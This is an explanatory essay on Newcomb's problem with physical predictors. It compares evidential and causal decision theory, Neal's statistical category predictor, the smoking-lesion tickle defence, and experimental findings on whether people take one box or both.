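# Newcomb's problem with physical predictors: whether a choice can affect a forecast, and whether a forecast can be revealed

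## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is part of the world

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcome. A predictor forecasts what a person will do and sets out money according to the forecast before the person chooses. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the puzzle around 1960. Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, published it in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about what the person should do.

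In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a god, and it is hard to say which ordinary facts about cause and effect still hold. But the predictor could also be a statistician with a questionnaire or a machine that scans brains. Its forecast is then an event in the chooser's world, with causes and effects, so we can ask how the forecast came to match the choice and what would happen if the chooser found out about it.

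### The boxes

A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents. Earlier, the predictor examined the chooser and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the contents. The chooser knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast.

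| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In 1974, Gardner printed a long letter from Nozick as his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. In the letter, Nozick restated the problem and suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. He also closed a loophole by stipulating that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the chooser to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss.

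Most people find the answer obvious but disagree about what it is. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, cites a survey in which about 60 per cent of the philosophers who took a side would take both boxes.

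### What the two theories count

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by what they would bring about. The difference comes down to one term in a formula:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a possible state of the world, and u(a, s) is what the chooser gets from that act in that state. Each sum runs over all the states. In Newcomb's problem, the two states are that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that it forecast two-boxing. A follower of EDT weights each state by its probability given the act. A follower of CDT uses the plain probability of each state, provided that the act cannot causally influence the states. The CDT formula is a simple case of one that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1981.

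Write R for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right, given the act that the chooser actually performs. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, assumes the same R for one-boxers and two-boxers and works the sums for R = 0.9:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

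So a follower of EDT takes one box, and by a wide margin.

For CDT, let p be the chooser's probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Then:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is, and R affects the values only through p. With R = 0.9, a chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both has p = 0.5, so taking one is worth $500,000 to her and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is already sure that she will take both, p = 0.1 and the values are $100,000 and $101,000. Under EDT, taking both is also worth $101,000, but taking one is worth $900,000. Nozick made a similar point about readers who thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. He wrote that two-boxers expect to leave with only $1,000 and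 still think it best to take both boxes.

How good must the predictor be for the theories to part? EDT favours one box when

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. With other sums of money the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so even a large prize only ten times the small one puts it at 0.55. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. Nozick's own intuition ran differently. He presumed that if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time everyone would take both boxes, and he called near-certainty crucial to the problem. Neal thinks he was wrong about what people would do. Many of the readers who wrote in had in fact worked out the 0.5005 figure and were content to act on it.

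However, R has to be the right probability for this particular chooser, given everything she knows about herself. Someone told that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time might suspect that she belongs to the tenth of the population it gets wrong. That suspicion is much harder to maintain at 99.99 per cent. And if she can work out the forecast from what she knows, her act is no longer evidence about it. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that, given her act, nothing she knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

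### Dominance, and what a correlation can show

Two-boxers can make their case from the payoff table, without the CDT formula. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it isn't. One act dominates another when it does better in every state, and it seems foolish to choose a dominated act.

Dominance reasoning can mislead, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when studying makes it more likely. So dominance reasoning is legitimate only under some condition, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about what that condition is.

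Many of the magazine's readers proposed that dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. That would block the two-boxer's dominance argument, since the million is much more likely to be there for a one-boxer. If the states are instead "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", they are independent of the act, but neither act dominates. One-boxing pays more if the forecast is right ($1,000,000 against $1,000), and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong ($1,001,000 against $0).

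Nozick had worked out this position himself but gave it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a bent for scholarship. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. Becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he decides on baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career has no effect on who his father is. Nozick concluded that dominance depends on whether the act influences the state, and that a probabilistic connection does not establish such influence.

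He was careful not to claim that an easy case proves dominance right in a hard one, since whatever makes the second case hard might also affect whether dominance applies.

Still, the general point about correlation is sound. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, because the bias affects both tosses, though the first has no effect on the second. A physical predictor is in a similar position. As *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) puts it, the predictor has to work from facts in its own past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal no faster than light could have reached it. The later choice isn't in that region. If the forecast is good, the obvious explanation is that some of the facts the predictor used also help cause the choice, or are at least correlated with its causes.

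Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws this as a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence. Arrows run to both the act and the forecast from the chooser's age, sex and education, and from the decision theory the chooser follows, which might show in eye movements or neural activity. No arrow runs from the act to the forecast, because the forecast came earlier, and none runs from the forecast to the act, because the chooser is unaware of the forecast.

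That last arrow matters when Sjölander asks which theory a policy-maker should want a whole population to follow. The answer depends on Δ, the amount by which the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing would rise if everyone switched from EDT to CDT. The CDT population ends up richer only if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.001 for Nozick's amounts. So being the kind of person who takes one box can make someone much richer, even though taking one box adds nothing to the boxes once the predictor has filled them. Two-boxers can accept this, because their claim is about which boxes to pick up, not about what sort of chooser to be.

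One-boxers and two-boxers also disagree about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. According to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), two-boxers assume that the forecast would have been the same, while one-boxers assume that the predictor would have foreseen the other choice. A past correlation between choices and forecasts is compatible with both views, so one has to know how the predictor works to settle which is right.

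### Four ways for a forecast to match a choice

A forecast and a choice might agree for any of these reasons.

- A common cause: some earlier factor influences both, as when a settled habit of caution shows up in a questionnaire on Monday and governs the choice on Tuesday.
- The choice causes the forecast: a hidden trapdoor under the opaque box removes the million if the chooser reaches for both boxes.
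- The forecast causes the choice: a hypnotist writes down "both boxes" and then makes the chooser take both.
- The same computation produces both: two computers run one program on one input, so that whatever the first prints as a forecast the second prints as a choice.

The common cause is the standard reading, and the one on which EDT and CDT disagree most clearly. With the trapdoor, taking both boxes causes the loss of the million, so followers of both theories take only one. Strictly, the trapdoor reacts to the act instead of forecasting it. A real forecast caused by the act would need an influence backwards in time. With the hypnotist, it is doubtful whether the chooser has a decision to make.

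The shared computation differs from the other cases. The two outputs have a common cause, since someone copied the program onto both machines, but a person could know every detail of the copying and still not know what the program will print. For that person, the outputs remain perfectly correlated. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, builds on this observation a theory that treats the chooser as a computation, includes uncertainty about the results of correlated computations in the causal diagram, and recommends one-boxing. It is open to dispute whether a follower of ordinary CDT should count such a link as causal.

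People easily confuse the choice with the thinking that comes before it. Several of Nozick's correspondents said that if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to consider the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box, and some hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor. A resolution made before the predictor examines the chooser can affect the forecast, and if the chooser sticks to it, it is a common cause of the forecast and the act. Neal insists that the chooser have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because the two theories conflict only over a decision made too late to influence what is in the boxes.

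The remaining possibility is influence backwards in time. Nozick said in 1969 that he would not consider it, and *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) points out that he required only high accuracy, not certainty. (Benford knew Newcomb, who said that he would just take the opaque box because there was no sense in fighting a godlike being.) Spencer reports an argument by Huw Price and Yang Liu about the nature of causation. If causal relations depend on the standpoint of the person deciding, then one-boxing may count as a cause of the million's being there, and CDT favours it just as EDT does. If causal relations are wholly objective, the choice has no such effect, but then Price and Liu find it mysterious why causation should decide what is rational. Spencer replies that rational choosers care about the value an option would actually have if they took it, and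 that causation matters only for working out that value.

### Whether the problem could ever arise

Some philosophers, and some of the magazine's readers, have thought the set-up impossible or nearly so. One reader, George Fredericks, a physicist in Texas, objected that a predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes before the choice, which would require collecting information faster than light. This objection is serious for a predictor that can never be wrong, but much weaker for one that needs to be right only 51 times in a hundred.

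Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considered possible explanations for the predictor's record. If there is trickery or backward causation, the chooser should take one box. If the record is luck, she should take both. If the predictor has infallible knowledge of her character, it is too late to advise her on what to do. He concluded that no conceivable situation fits the whole intended description. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that the situation with a 90 per cent accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person", but he accepts that some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma have the same structure. In that game, two people each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. If they think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

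In the 2018 collection, José Luis Bermúdez makes a more precise objection, which the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) presents with approval in *against newcomb*. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and causes smoking by making people want to smoke. A woman who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking gives her no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Bermúdez argues that it always applies, because a person faces the dilemma only if she can work out what EDT and CDT each recommend, and to do that she must know her own probabilities and preferences. Once she knows them, her act is no longer evidence about the common cause, and the two theories agree. The same difficulty applies to Nozick's would-be academic, whose liking for scholarship is evidence about his father before he chooses.

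The claim about self-knowledge is the weak point. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, objects that decision theory requires people to choose in line with their beliefs and desires, but not to know what those are. The post also describes a nearly practical set-up. The chooser has just taken a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter tells her that she took the same pill yesterday and faced the same two boxes, and that today's opaque box contains $1,000 if she took one box yesterday and nothing if she took both. The transparent box holds $10. Her earlier choice serves as the forecast. Such a pill may not exist, but the chooser only has to believe the story, and according to the post, many people in her place would probably give it a credence above 0.8.

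Bermúdez ended his essay with a challenge to describe in full a decision problem that meets the conditions, and to explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal responds with a predictor that uses present-day statistics to sort people into categories. He grants that money and ethics will probably keep anyone from building it, but a feasible design is enough to answer the doubters' claim that nobody could face such a problem. His answer covers only moderately accurate predictors. He argues that near-perfect forecasts would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. He leaves out the perfect predictor because he can't see how one could exist or how a chooser could be certain of having met one.

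### Forecasts as events

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes between external and embedded predictors of a deterministic universe, one in which the state at any moment, together with the laws, fixes every later state. An external predictor is an imagined observer outside the universe who knows its complete initial state and its laws and can calculate everything that will happen. This observer's forecasts are not events in the universe and have no effects there. An embedded predictor, such as a person or a computer, is part of the universe whose events it forecasts.

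An embedded predictor makes its forecast at a particular time and place. In Rummens and Cuypers's set-up, someone asks the predictor at time t0 to forecast whether an agent will choose 0 or 1. At t1 the predictor prints a digit on a slip of paper, and at t2 the agent chooses. The forecast P is correct if it equals the act A. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box serves the same purpose as the slip. A million dollars in the box is a physical record of the forecast, which the chooser could read if the box were transparent.

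A forecast that reaches the chooser before the act is a revealed forecast. Once she has it, it can become one of the causes of what she does, and the predictor has to reckon with that. Let r(f) be the act that she performs on learning forecast f. The forecast is self-consistent if

r(f) = f

or, in words, if it is still true after she has reacted to it. When the forecast is public, it must still be true after everyone has reacted. A chooser who takes both boxes whatever anyone tells her has one self-consistent forecast, "both boxes". A chooser who does whatever the forecast says has two, and the predictor can announce either one and be right. A chooser who always does the opposite has none, which is the case that Rummens and Cuypers use to show that even a predictor with unlimited computing power can fail in a deterministic universe. The external predictor never meets this difficulty, because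 its forecast doesn't reach anyone who could react to it.

Any physical predictor then raises two questions. Does the choice causally affect the forecast, or do the two match for some other reason? And could someone tell the chooser the forecast, leave her able to act on it, and still have it come true?

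## A predictor that sorts people into categories

Someone could start building a predictor today with a questionnaire. Neal proposed such a design in answer to philosophers who doubt that anybody could face Newcomb's problem. It sorts people by ordinary traits, measures how often each group takes one box, and forecasts from those rates. The method works if one-boxing is more common in some groups than in others, and it requires no theory of how people make decisions. Groups differ on average in almost everything else, so it would be surprising if they didn't differ in this.

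The available figures suggest that different groups of people tend to choose differently. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that draws on the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, finds that philosophers and atheists lean towards taking both boxes, while theists and the forum's readers lean towards taking only one.

A trait can help predict the choice without influencing it. One of Neal's sample categories consists of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Being short probably doesn't make anyone take one box, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and sex might affect the choice. These four yes-or-no traits give 16 categories, and the predictor can split any of them further.

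### The same accuracy for both kinds of chooser

Neal's worked example has two categories. The larger holds 80 per cent of people, of whom 5 per cent take one box. The smaller holds the other 20 per cent, of whom 55 per cent take one box. Among 1,000 people the numbers are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
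| Everyone | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Newcomb's problem, as Neal defines it, has a single accuracy R for both acts. Forecasting whatever most people in each category do, which is two-boxing in the larger and one-boxing in the smaller, gives unequal accuracies. That rule is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (0.733) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (0.894). Neal's predictor therefore randomises. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. Compared with the first rule, it is right about between five and six more one-boxers and wrong about roughly 106 more two-boxers, so its accuracy is 0.770 for both. No other set of probabilities gives a higher equal accuracy.

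With any number of categories, let wᵢ be the share of people in category i, qᵢ the proportion of them who take one box, and pᵢ the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. The accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers are then

R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

and the predictor chooses the pᵢ so that R₁ = R₂ = R. This can lead to some odd-looking forecasts. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40 per cent take one box, and everybody else takes both. The best equal accuracy is 0.941, and to reach it the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for 94 per cent of a category in which most people take both boxes.

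In the two-category example, requiring equal accuracy lowers the overall share of correct forecasts from about 87 per cent, under the obvious rule, to about 77 per cent, under the randomised rule. A remark by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which Neal quotes, shows why equal accuracy is still worth requiring. When Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he thought almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing for everyone and be right about 90 per cent of the time. But such a predictor would never put the million in the box, and a chooser who knew how it worked would have no reason, under either theory, to take one box.

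### Finding the rates

The shares wᵢ are easy to estimate by sampling people and counting how many fall into each category. The one-boxing rates qᵢ are harder to estimate, because people may not do with a real million what they say they would do with an imaginary one. Neal's predictor therefore has to recruit people from each category, tell them falsely that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of accuracy R, and observe what they choose. No accurate predictor exists at this stage, so the evidence for its record has to be fake. Neal suggests bribing people to pose as satisfied past participants.

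The predictor then checks whether the rates it observed would allow forecasts of accuracy R. If they wouldn't, it recruits new people, tells them a smaller R and tries again. It can't reuse the old data, because the accuracy people are told may affect how many of them take one box. The search ends when the announced R is true of the people who heard it. The search could in principle fail, because people who heard 0.7 might behave in a way that permits only 0.65, those who heard 0.65 might permit only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this is unlikely. People who trust the predictor less may take both boxes more often, but he sees little reason why they should become harder to predict.

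The first real participants may need to hear some fake testimonials too. Later participants can hear about the predictor's true record. From then on, the predictor has accuracy R, and participants believe this on good evidence.

Twenty yes-or-no traits make more than a million categories, and the predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of people to fill them all. Neal would instead fit a statistical model that lets the traits and the choice interact only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters. The predictor uses the model to estimate each person's chance of one-boxing and sorts people into a few bands by that estimate. It then measures the actual rate of one-boxing in each band on a fresh sample. Even if the model is badly wrong, the measured rates are still right, though the bands may be less informative.

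### What the chooser may know about herself

An accurate record isn't enough, because of Neal's condition that nothing the chooser knows should change her estimate of the accuracy. In symbols:

P(forecast is right | she takes one box, and all she knows) = R

P(forecast is right | she takes both boxes, and all she knows) = R

A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing, shows how easily this can fail. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, makes forecasts for a game show. A working parent takes one box and wins the million. A philosophy graduate student, whose classmates have been scoffing at the parent, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Cassandra asked the student only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. Neal points out that the student therefore knows the million-dollar box is empty before she chooses. Cassandra's forecast is based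 only on the student's category, and the student has just heard what people in that category think. Her best choice is to take both boxes and get the $1,000, and followers of EDT would agree.

The two-category example shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose that a chooser knows she is in the larger category and knows the predictor's rule. Her chance of finding the million is then 0.139 whatever she does:

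V(one box) = 0.139 × $1,000,000 = $139,000

V(both boxes) = 0.139 × $1,001,000 + 0.861 × $1,000 = $140,000

EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes, because doing so yields an extra $1,000. If the predictor told everyone their category and its rule, and people followed either theory, they would all take both boxes, and the rates behind the rule would soon be out of date.

Now suppose that she knows the rule, the shares and the rates, but not her own category, perhaps because the predictor sorts people by brain volume or by a gene. Her act is then evidence about her category, which is all the predictor had to go on. If she takes one box, the chance that she belongs to the smaller category is 110/150, or 0.733. Everyone in that category gets the million, as do 13.9 per cent of the larger category, so her chance of getting it is 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770. If she takes both, the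 chance that she is in the larger category is 760/850, or 0.894, and the chance that the box is empty is 0.894 × 0.861 = 0.770, so the condition holds exactly.

In intermediate cases, someone may know her category but have no idea what people like her usually do, so her own choice is a small sample of their behaviour. The condition still holds exactly if nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another. Otherwise it holds roughly or not at all. If the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7 and the categories contain 80 and 20 per cent of people, a chooser who starts with no opinion about how people in each category usually choose should give the forecast a 0.717 chance of being right if she is in the larger category and 0.631 if she is in the smaller. In the worst case that Neal tabulates, a member of the smaller category who began with different expectations about the two categories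 and then takes both boxes should give the forecast only a 0.287 chance of being right.

Private facts work in the same way. The chooser may have read Nozick, or developed a headache while thinking. If such a fact puts her in a subgroup containing a fifth of the population, and she has no idea which choice it makes people more likely to make, her confidence in a forecast with accuracy 0.7 falls to about 0.56. That is still above 0.5005, the point above which the two theories recommend different choices. Suppose, however, that choosers randomise. Half the population takes one box with probability 0.8, the other half does so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the halves apart. Its accuracy is 0.8, but anyone who has settled on her odds can work out the forecast about her before she draws.

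Neal thinks private knowledge is the biggest threat to his design. The predictor can reduce the threat by keeping the categories secret, or by making them so narrow that people who think they are unusual are common in their own category. He admits that only an experiment could show whether this would work on actual people, who know so much about themselves. But the design is easy to imagine, which is all his reply to the doubters requires.

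### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The tickle defence of EDT also depends on private knowledge. It is usually discussed in the context of the smoking lesion problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In Ahmed's version, Susan believes that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion, and nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke. But smoking would be evidence that she will get lung cancer, so a follower of EDT apparently has to abstain.

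The defence is that Susan has already had the bad news from her craving, the "tickle" T, and that smoking adds nothing to it:

P(cancer | she smokes, and T) = P(cancer | T)

Ellery Eells extended the argument to Newcomb's problem, as Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023). Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only through her beliefs and desires. A fact about those beliefs and desires is a "metatickle", which she can know by reflecting. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Eells thought naive EDT mistakenly treats a common cause of the act and the state as if it made the state depend on the act. In his own account, someone who follows EDT smokes and takes both boxes.

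With a category predictor, a chooser who feels the tickle in effect knows their own category. If they feel drawn to one box and know that the predictor sorts people by exactly that feeling, they are in the same position as the student who knew what Cassandra had asked. So when the tickle defence works, the case doesn't meet Neal's condition and no longer separates the theories. Ahmed similarly says that if Susan can feel the tickle, her case isn't the kind of smoking lesion problem that could test EDT.

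Neal thinks that a common cause could influence a choice in a way the chooser can't notice beforehand, by influencing which decision rule she follows. He imagines that everybody wants to smoke, though much less than they want to avoid cancer, and that everybody believes smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Some smoke and some abstain. Researchers then find that the smokers do get more cancer, that smoking doesn't cause it, and that smokers and abstainers have the same beliefs and desires. The remaining explanation is a lesion that causes cancer and also makes people reason like followers of CDT. Nobody feels a tickle, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

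Eells and Ahmed both considered this possibility and rejected it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also have to cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule would make no difference to whether they smoked. This is right about the ordinary version, but everyone in Neal's story has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that no lesion could change which rule a rational person follows. This assumes that everyone involved has already found the correct decision theory, which fifty years of disagreement about Newcomb's problem makes doubtful. The assumption would also undermine the original problem, since perfectly rational choosers would all do the same thing and anyone could forecast their choice.

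Another attempt to rescue the defence relies on the process of deciding. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, held that a person acts on the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act tells her nothing further. Huttegger, following Skyrms, describes how this could happen. As the chooser leans towards one box, she becomes more confident that the million is there. This changes how she values each act, and so how she leans, and the process repeats until there is nothing left to learn. Skyrms showed that this doesn't reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger uses a different model of deliberation to get them to agree more widely, though they still disagree when a chooser expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

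*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* raises a simpler difficulty about timing. Smoking stops being bad news only once Susan is certain that she will smoke, and by then she has already decided. The post also gives an example in which introspection fails. Susan believes that carriers of the gene want to smoke so strongly that they would accept cancer for it, while other people feel a weak desire at most. She doesn't have the gene, but she can't tell this from how she feels. Not smoking would then be excellent evidence that she is safe, so EDT favours not smoking. The tickle defence therefore works for choosers who can detect what the predictor detected, and a careful predictor would choose categories that choosers couldn't detect in themselves.

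### Shafir and Tversky's program

Psychologists have tested people's choices with something close to a category predictor, though the predictor was imaginary. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had 40 people play several dozen rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then offered them a bonus problem. They told participants that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their choices during the session and predicted their choice in the bonus problem. One box held 20 points. The other held 250 points or nothing, depending on the prediction. They also told participants that 92 per cent of those who had taken only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17 per cent of those who had taken both.

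Sixty-five per cent took one box. There was no program, but the experimenters later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly classified about 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. They chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people, so these figures are probably too high. Still, the result makes Neal's proposal look more practical, since a few dozen answers to related questions may be enough to predict choices clearly better than chance.

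Neal doesn't count this as a real Newcomb problem. The advertised accuracies were unequal (92 per cent for one-boxers, 83 for two-boxers), which he thinks is a minor fault. The larger prize was worth about a dollar, so people may have cared more about seeming clever or finishing than about the money. The whole session took about 40 minutes, which left little time to think. And nobody knows whether the participants believed that the advertised record applied to them. Ahmed suspected that they took the program to be reading their first inclinations, in which case each of them could feel the tickle. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* sets a looser standard, under which a person faces the problem as long as she believes that somebody has predicted her choice. On that view the lie about MIT doesn't matter much, but the small prize and the hurry still do.

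Shafir and Tversky explained the one-boxing as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they know is already settled. They had seen a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice but would defect if they knew it, whether the other player had cooperated or defected.

Later experiments fit this explanation, but they also suggest that the wording matters a lot. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online studies in which a game-show host offers $1,000 and a machine has put $1 million in the player's bank account if it forecast a refusal. In the first study, 85 per cent of the 99 people in the final sample refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box. The second study added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before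 the show, and asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes, including those in which the machine is wrong. In that study, 66 per cent of 92 people took the $1,000. The cause of the reversal isn't certain, because the second study also recruited from a different website and both studies excluded about seven in ten participants, mostly for inattention or confusion. The paper attributes most of the reversal to the extra questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also told people where the forecast came from. Anyone building a category predictor may therefore find that one-boxing rates measured with one set of instructions are useless with another.

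### Why aren't you rich?

None of this settles what a chooser ought to do. In the best-known argument for one-boxing, usually written "Why ain'cha rich?", one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so clever. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, sums it up as the claim that one-boxing has a foreseeably better return. Most one-boxers predictably leave with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxers usually reply that one-boxers are richer because their boxes had more money in them, not because they chose better.

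Neal first applies the taunt to Susan. If she smokes and falls ill, an abstainer could ask why she is dying if she is so smart. She can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own and that abstaining would not have removed it. Few people would find her answer evasive. *Functional Decision Theory* nevertheless holds that the agent who does best overall smokes in Susan's case and takes one box in Newcomb's. That combination is harder to defend when the predictor sorts people into categories. Such a predictor uses only some of the chooser's traits, much as a doctor might know about the lesion, and has no information about how she reasons.

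Neal then takes the individual forecasts away. In his "impersonal" Newcomb problem the predictor estimates what proportion of a whole population takes one box. If it is more than half, the million goes into everybody's opaque box, and if it is less than half, into nobody's. Choosers know that the proportion is either R or 1 − R, but not which. (Finding a suitable R takes the same trial and error as before, and the same lies.) A chooser who thinks the two equally likely, and considers herself typical, should treat her own choice as a sample of one:

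P(proportion is R | she takes one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

So she should think the million is there with probability R if she takes one box, and missing with probability R if she takes both. For R = 0.8, the expected value under EDT is $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both. Followers of CDT still take both.

The taunt that one-boxers end up richer now fails. If 80 per cent of the population take one box, everyone gets $1 million and the two-boxers get an extra $1,000. If only 20 per cent do, the one-boxers get nothing and the two-boxers get $1,000. The two-boxers end up richer in either population, even though they expect to be poor and the one-boxers expect to be rich.

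An evidentialist could answer by pooling 1,000 people from each of the two possible populations. Of the 1,000 one-boxers among them, 800 have the million and 200 have nothing, an average of $800,000. The 1,000 two-boxers average $201,000. These averages match the values that EDT gave, and they favor one-boxing. But the one-boxers' advantage comes entirely from there being more of them in the population where everybody gets the million, and nobody can join that population by taking one box. Followers of EDT know this and don't change their view. So the impersonal problem doesn't refute their calculation, but it does make the taunt much less persuasive, because the taunt was supposed to compare the winnings of two people in front of the same predictor.

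Neal then returns to individual forecasts. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion, reading and family. The predictor may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. The chooser doesn't know which of these differences explains the match between forecasts and choices, or how. But she can see that, whatever the explanation is, taking both boxes would be better if she knew it. Neal concludes that taking both is also better when she doesn't know it. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because a town full of people offers too many possible causes to picture, whereas the lesion case has only two possibilities.

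### Paying to learn one's gene

Evidentialists object to the step from "better whatever I would learn" to "better now". Schwarz presents a familiar form of this step in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. The chooser has a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, and the chooser knows this without hearing from her.

In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, Pollock (2010) describes a predictor that relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. The chooser can take a genetic test to learn which variant she has. The test is free in one version of the case and costs $500 in another. Pollock thinks everyone would agree that she should take both boxes once she has the result, whichever it is. He infers that she should also take both without the test, and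 that paying $500 for it would be a waste.

Whether a follower of EDT would pay for the test depends on what paying is evidence of. Suppose the variants are equally common and one-boxing is 90 per cent reliable evidence of the favourable one. If paying is no evidence about her gene, taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000 to her, less the fee. One-boxing untested is worth $900,000, so she should refuse the test even if it is free. But perhaps the only people who pay are those who reason as followers of EDT do, and they mostly carry the favourable variant. If paying is as good a sign as one-boxing, then paying and taking both boxes is worth $900,500, and she should pay. Under the first assumption she avoids free information because it would change what she does, and under the second she spends $500 to justify taking a second box that she could have taken without the test. Neal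 discusses the second pattern for the lesion that influences decision rules, where EDT seems to recommend paying for a diagnosis and then smoking whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational.

Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because the chooser's act is a symptom of what is in the box before the test but not after it. According to EDT, this difference matters, so its followers can consistently take one box before the test and both after it. Insisting that the right choice must be the same in both situations assumes that only causal influence counts, which is the point in dispute.

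The reply is sound, and Neal's own analysis supports it, since his condition on private knowledge holds before the test and fails afterwards. Pollock's argument therefore can't show that EDT is inconsistent, but it does show that a follower of EDT has to accept that she may turn down $1,000 while knowing that any full report on her genes, or on the box, would make her take it. Some will find that intolerable, while others will point to the $900,000. Neal finds it intolerable, and for this kind of predictor it is hard to see what he has overlooked, but his case rests on a comparison with the smoking lesion that committed evidentialists can reject.

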